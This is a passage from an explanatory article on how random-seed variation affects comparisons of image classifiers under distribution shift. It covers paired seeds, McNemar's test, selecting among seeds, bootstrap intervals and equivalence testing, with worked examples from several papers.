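These thresholds depend on s, which is hard to estimate accurately from a few runs. The table shows the 95% confidence range for the true spread as a multiple of the estimate, assuming accuracy across seeds follows a bell curve.

| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
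| 50 | 0.84 | 1.25 |

An estimate of the spread from three runs will be less than half the true value more than one time in five. A researcher who planned an experiment from an estimate that low would train less than a quarter of the networks needed, because the required number grows with the square of the spread.

A small sample also raises the significance threshold. With three runs per recipe, the gap must exceed 2.78 standard errors rather than 1.96. A test that uses 1.96 will find a significant difference between equally accurate recipes 12% of the time.

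When two recipes have only a few runs each, every run of one can beat every run of the other by chance. If the recipes are equally good, this happens a third of the time with two runs each, one time in ten with three, and one time in 35 with four.

### When reusing seeds helps

Many researchers train every recipe with the same seeds, such as 0, 1 and 2, and compare the results seed by seed. If the scores of same-seed runs have correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference is

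2s²(1 − ρ)/n.

A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs needed. With a correlation of 0 there is no gain, and the analysis loses some precision because it estimates the spread from n differences instead of 2n scores. With three runs per recipe, for example, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 2.78 to 4.30.

Using the same seed for two training recipes does little by itself to make their errors similar. Changing one bit of one starting weight changes a network's errors about as much as a new seed does, so a change of recipe should quickly erase whatever the two runs had in common. Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training a classifier and correlated the scores that pairs of networks gave to the same images. The correlation was 0.878 for pairs with the same seed and 0.876 for pairs with different seeds.

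Pairing can greatly reduce the variation in a comparison when the two runs share trained weights. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, studied a vision transformer that processes a whole image and then four close-up crops. They compared two versions, one of which was trained further from the other's weights and learned when to stop processing crops. On a dataset of bird species, the accuracies of the two versions had standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.18 points over three seeds. If the runs were unrelated, the difference in accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.26 points, but the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.02. On ImageNet-R, however, pairing the same two versions did not reduce the variation.

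Pairing also suits the ten DenseNets trained on Camelyon17-WILDS. Most of the variation in their accuracy comes from the original training seed, so a researcher comparing two ways of retraining the last layer should apply both to each of the ten networks.

### Better model, better recipe, better family

A hospital choosing between two finished classifiers only needs to know which one works better. The results other seeds would have produced are irrelevant to that choice, so one run of each is enough. The remaining uncertainty comes from the sample of test images.

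Suppose two models classify the same 10,000 sketches. Model A alone is right on 640 of them, and model B alone on 560, so A leads by 0.8 percentage points. If the models were equally accurate, each of those 1,200 sketches would be equally likely to favor either model, and the lead would have a standard deviation of √1,200/10,000, or 0.35 points. A lead of at least 0.8 points in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test.

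Li and colleagues applied this test to fixed models on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The early-stopping model scored 0.21 points below a model with an extra detail crop, with a 95% interval from −0.40 to −0.02. After correction for two comparisons, the p-value was 0.064. They note that the interval covers only the choice of images and that measuring variation between seeds requires separate runs.

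Someone who plans to train a new network needs to know which recipe is better on average over seeds. One run of each recipe can support a conclusion about this only if the gap in accuracy is well above 2.77 s, where s is the standard deviation across seeds. The value of s has to come from other experiments and is therefore rough, since the spread on one corruption can differ severalfold between recipes.

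A claim that vision transformers as a family are more robust than convolutional networks requires several architectures from each family, ideally with the same pretraining data. If the architectures in a family have a spread of σ_arch, the variance of the family's mean over m architectures with k runs each is

(σ²_arch + σ²_seed/k)/m.

On the artworks in PACS, the spread was 3.8 points between architectures and 0.7 between seeds. With one run of each of ten architectures, the standard error of the mean is 1.22 points. Training each architecture ten times would reduce it only to 1.20, whereas doubling the number of architectures would reduce it to 0.86. For estimating the mean across architectures, single runs of many architectures are therefore a better use of computing time than many runs of a few.

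### Choosing the best of several seeds

The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On pixelated photographs that is 3.7 percentage points, so choosing a good seed would be worthwhile if a researcher could identify one. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely helps to identify it. Three of the eight ResNet-18 runs in *Suppress and Diversify* tied for the highest ImageNet accuracy, and those three include both the best and the worst of the eight on ImageNet-C.

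Identifying the best run takes labelled images from the shifted distribution. If v is the variance that sampling noise adds to each run's validation score, the expected gain from choosing among ten runs is

1.54 s²/√(s² + v).

The gain is about 1.9 points with 100 labelled pixelated photographs and 3.3 points with 1,000. On sketches, the gain would be only 0.4 points even with perfect knowledge, and about 0.1 points with 1,000 labelled sketches.

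*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) shows roughly how much labelled test images can help in choosing a network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed, a framework for testing methods that aim to work on unfamiliar kinds of images. For each method and test domain (one kind of image, such as cartoons), they trained 20 networks with randomly drawn settings. Choosing among the 20 with labelled images from the test domain, rather than from the training domains, raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 67.0% to 68.9%. On photographs from wildlife cameras, it rose from 47.2% to 52.7%. The networks differed in settings as well as seed, so the gain from choosing a seed alone could be smaller.

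Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept selection on the test domain as a valid way to benchmark methods, and they ask researchers who use it to say so. Such selection also makes a comparison unfair when only one method benefits. If a paper compared the best of ten runs of its own method on pixelated photographs with a single run of the baseline, its method would gain an average advantage of 3.7 points from selection alone. The images used to choose a run therefore can't also serve as the final test.

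### The seed table in *Suppress and Diversify*

The method in *Suppress and Diversify* keeps the first-layer filters that react least to corruption and replaces the others with flipped or shuffled copies. The paper tests the method's stability with eight runs of ResNet-18 and compares them with one baseline result.

| Run | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.2 | 32.9 |
| 1 | 68.5 | 34.2 |
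| 2 | 68.4 | 35.1 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 34.9 |
| 4 | 68.5 | 35.3 |
| 5 | 68.3 | 35.4 |
| 6 | 68.2 | 35.0 |
| 7 | 68.2 | 35.8 |
| 8 | 68.5 | 37.6 |
| Mean of the eight | 68.35 | 35.4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 1.0 |

The variance between runs is minimal on clean images, but on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C the runs span 3.4 points, more than the average gain of 2.5 points over the baseline. The paper describes the variance as minimal on both.

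All eight runs beat the only baseline score. If the method had no effect, the baseline would be the lowest of the nine scores one time in nine. A calculation that assumes normally distributed scores with equal variance gives p ≈ 0.05. Leaving out the exceptionally good run 8 lowers the average gain to 2.2 points but strengthens the evidence (p ≈ 0.006), because the remaining scores are much closer together. The same calculation gives stronger evidence that the method lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 0.85 points (p < 0.001).

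The rest of the paper gives stronger evidence than the seed table. It compares training with and without the method for 28 combinations of convolutional network and training recipe, apparently with one run each. Average error on ImageNet-C fell in all 28. If the method had no effect, error would be equally likely to rise or fall in each comparison, and the chance of 28 improvements would be less than one in 200 million. Unless the paper left out unfavourable results, chance differences between seeds cannot explain these results. On a smaller version of ImageNet-C with 100 classes, error also fell for three of four newer architectures.

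Comparisons with smaller differences are less reliable. Six ways of altering the copied filters gave ImageNet-C accuracies from 34.9% to 35.6%, and the paper adopted the one that scored 35.6%. Several of its tables list the default settings, with scores from 34.3% to 35.6%, so the choice could easily reflect chance. For ResNet-50, the method leads its closest competitor without strong augmentation by 1.3 points, based on the score in the competitor's own paper. With a spread of 1.0 points, chance would often produce that lead. Other choices clearly matter, since keeping only 5% of the original filters reduced ImageNet-C accuracy to 28.2%.

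### Rankings that change when researchers repeat them

Li and colleagues first compared their variants on ImageNet-R with one run each. The variant with an extra detail crop scored 85.9%, and the variant that also blurred the edges of some crops scored 85.1%. In a later experiment with three seeds per variant, the order reversed, with the first averaging 85.2% and the second 85.3%.

| Comparison on ImageNet-R, three seeds | Mean difference (points) | 95% interval |
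|---|---|---|
| Detail and blur minus detail only | +0.10 | −0.62 to 0.82 |
| Early stopping minus detail and blur | −0.13 | −1.17 to 0.90 |
| Early stopping minus detail only | −0.03 | −1.79 to 1.72 |

All three intervals include zero, but Li and colleagues note that this does not show the variants are equal. These networks were trained on 90% of ImageNet-R and tested on the remaining 3,000 images, so the test did not involve a shift. A new kind of image could produce a larger spread.

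The results in the single-run table also depend on the choice of epoch. For each variant, the table reports accuracy at the epoch that scored highest on the evaluation images themselves. At the final epoch, the detail variant scored 84.87% and the early-stopping variant 84.90%, which again reverses their order. Choosing the best epoch had raised the detail variant's score by 1.0 points and the early-stopping variant's by 0.7.

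For DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven datasets. They ran the entire study three times, rather than repeating only the final training runs, and used new settings, starting weights and data splits each time, training 45,900 networks in total. When they chose settings using the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best specialised method 67.2%.

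Repeated runs also showed which differences were real. On wildlife photographs, one method beat ordinary training by 2.1 points, but the standard error of that gap was about 1.5 points. On DomainNet, Group DRO was 7.5 points worse than ordinary training, with a standard error of about 0.3 points.

Ordinary training in DomainBed also beat the best earlier published averages by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the four datasets that the paper compares. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning explain this. Running more seeds in the earlier papers would not have revealed the problem, because their baselines used weaker training recipes.

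A recent benchmark extends this kind of study to video, audio and other signals. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks with nine methods. One of its datasets, HAC, shows actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. Networks train on two of these groups and are tested on the third. With three seeds, the leading methods and ordinary training had these average accuracies:

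| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Published standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| MOOSA | 70.95 | 1.26 |
| SimMMDG | 70.81 | 1.13 |
| MBCD | 70.17 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary training | 68.93 | 1.59 |

The three leaders are too close to rank. Whether MOOSA beats ordinary training is less clear. With the published standard deviations of the average over the three test groups, the two-point gap has a p-value of about 0.16. But for both methods, that standard deviation matches the mean of the standard deviations on the individual groups. The average would vary that much only if a seed that does well on one group does equally well on the others. If the results on the three groups are independent, p falls to about 0.04. MOOSA was also the best of eight methods, which weakens that evidence.

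The rankings for individual seeds suggest that some differences are real. SimMMDG and MOOSA took the top two places under all three seeds. If all nine methods were equally good, some pair would do this in only one of every 1,296 studies on average. Overlapping standard deviations are therefore not enough to conclude that two methods perform alike.

These four papers cannot show how common single-run comparisons are. There seems to be no published survey of how many computer vision papers report results for several seeds on shifted test sets.

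### Reporting methods and their costs

The easiest improvement is to publish the score of every run, along with the number of runs and how the researchers chose them. This requires no extra training and lets readers spot an outlier such as run 8 of *Suppress and Diversify*.

Seeds are only one source of variation. According to Knopov and Shvai, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) split the variance of benchmark results into its sources and studied how it makes improvements harder to detect. Those sources include data sampling as well as starting weights and data order, and their combined effect is often as large as the improvements that papers report. Repeating every random choice, as DomainBed did, captures more of this variation, but it tripled the number of networks trained for the study, from 15,300 to 45,900.

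A bootstrap can combine the uncertainty from runs and images without further training. It draws a random sample of each recipe's runs, with repeats allowed, and one random sample of test images to use for every run. It then recalculates the accuracy gap between the recipes. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval.

Knopov and Shvai tested this method in simulations. When variation between seeds dominated, 95% bootstrap intervals made by resampling only the images contained the true difference about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs. Resampling both runs and images raised this to 84% with two runs per method and to 94% to 95% with five to eight. For Camelyon17-WILDS, the bootstrap should resample whole slides rather than patches.

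Showing that two recipes perform equally well requires a different test. A difference that is not significant may only mean that there were too few runs. An equivalence test starts with a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. It declares the recipes equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. For an 80% chance of success when the recipes are exactly equal, the number of runs per recipe is about

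n ≥ 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × s²/δ² ≈ 17.1 s²/δ².

With a one-point margin, the formula gives about 99 runs for pixelation and 700 for Camelyon17-WILDS. Knopov and Shvai advise at least five runs even when it gives fewer.

In an earlier comparison of two training methods with two runs each, the methods differed by 0.0056 in AUC. The equivalence test, with a margin of 0.01, gave a 90% interval from −0.032 to 0.043, so the comparison could not establish equivalence. Even if the methods had been identical, two runs each would have established equivalence only about 3% of the time. By the formula, the test needs 12 runs per method, or about 42 if the true difference equals the observed one. Because the spread was estimated from so few runs, the plausible range around the estimate of 12 extends from 4 into the thousands.

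A pilot experiment can provide a better estimate of the spread, but the study planned from it is often too small. Knopov and Shvai simulated this with the 1,000 CIFAR-10 runs they had analysed. After a pilot of five runs per method, two-thirds of the planned studies were too small, and the success rate was 66% instead of 80%. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of the spread raised the success rate to 80%, but it also raised the average total number of runs from 34 to 50.

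### Large effects and limited computing budgets

Repeated training takes a lot of compute. In *Suppress and Diversify*, one epoch of ordinary ResNet-50 training takes 2,294 seconds, so a 90-epoch run takes about 57 hours. Training two recipes 90 times each would occupy the same hardware for more than a year. Li and colleagues report about 210 GPU-hours for one ImageNet run of their detail variant, and their repeated-seed experiments use only smaller datasets.

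Some differences are so large that repeating the runs would add little. On pixelated photographs, BiT beats ResNet-50 by 35.8 points, while the single-run threshold for those two networks is about 5 points. On HAC, Dong and colleagues found that a CLIP model with no training on the task scored 91.1% and the best trained method scored 71.0%, a gap that a different training seed could not plausibly close.

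A large gap on one dataset may still not carry over to another. On videos of kitchen activities, the same CLIP model scored 33.0%, while the best trained method scored 64.9%. CLIP also had far more pretraining data, so neither result isolates the effect of its architecture or training method.

A limited budget can even favour single runs when the claim is about a method's average effect across many networks. Suppose the method's true benefit varies between networks with standard deviation τ. With m networks and k runs of each network with and without the method, the variance of the estimated average benefit is

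(τ² + 2s²/k)/m.

If the total number of runs is fixed, doubling the runs per network, k, halves the number of networks, m. The seed term then stays the same while the τ² term doubles, so the best design trains each network once and includes as many networks as possible. The 28 paired comparisons in *Suppress and Diversify* follow this design and support the paper's general claim well. They cannot show how much one particular network will gain, which would take repeated runs of both the method and the baseline on that network.
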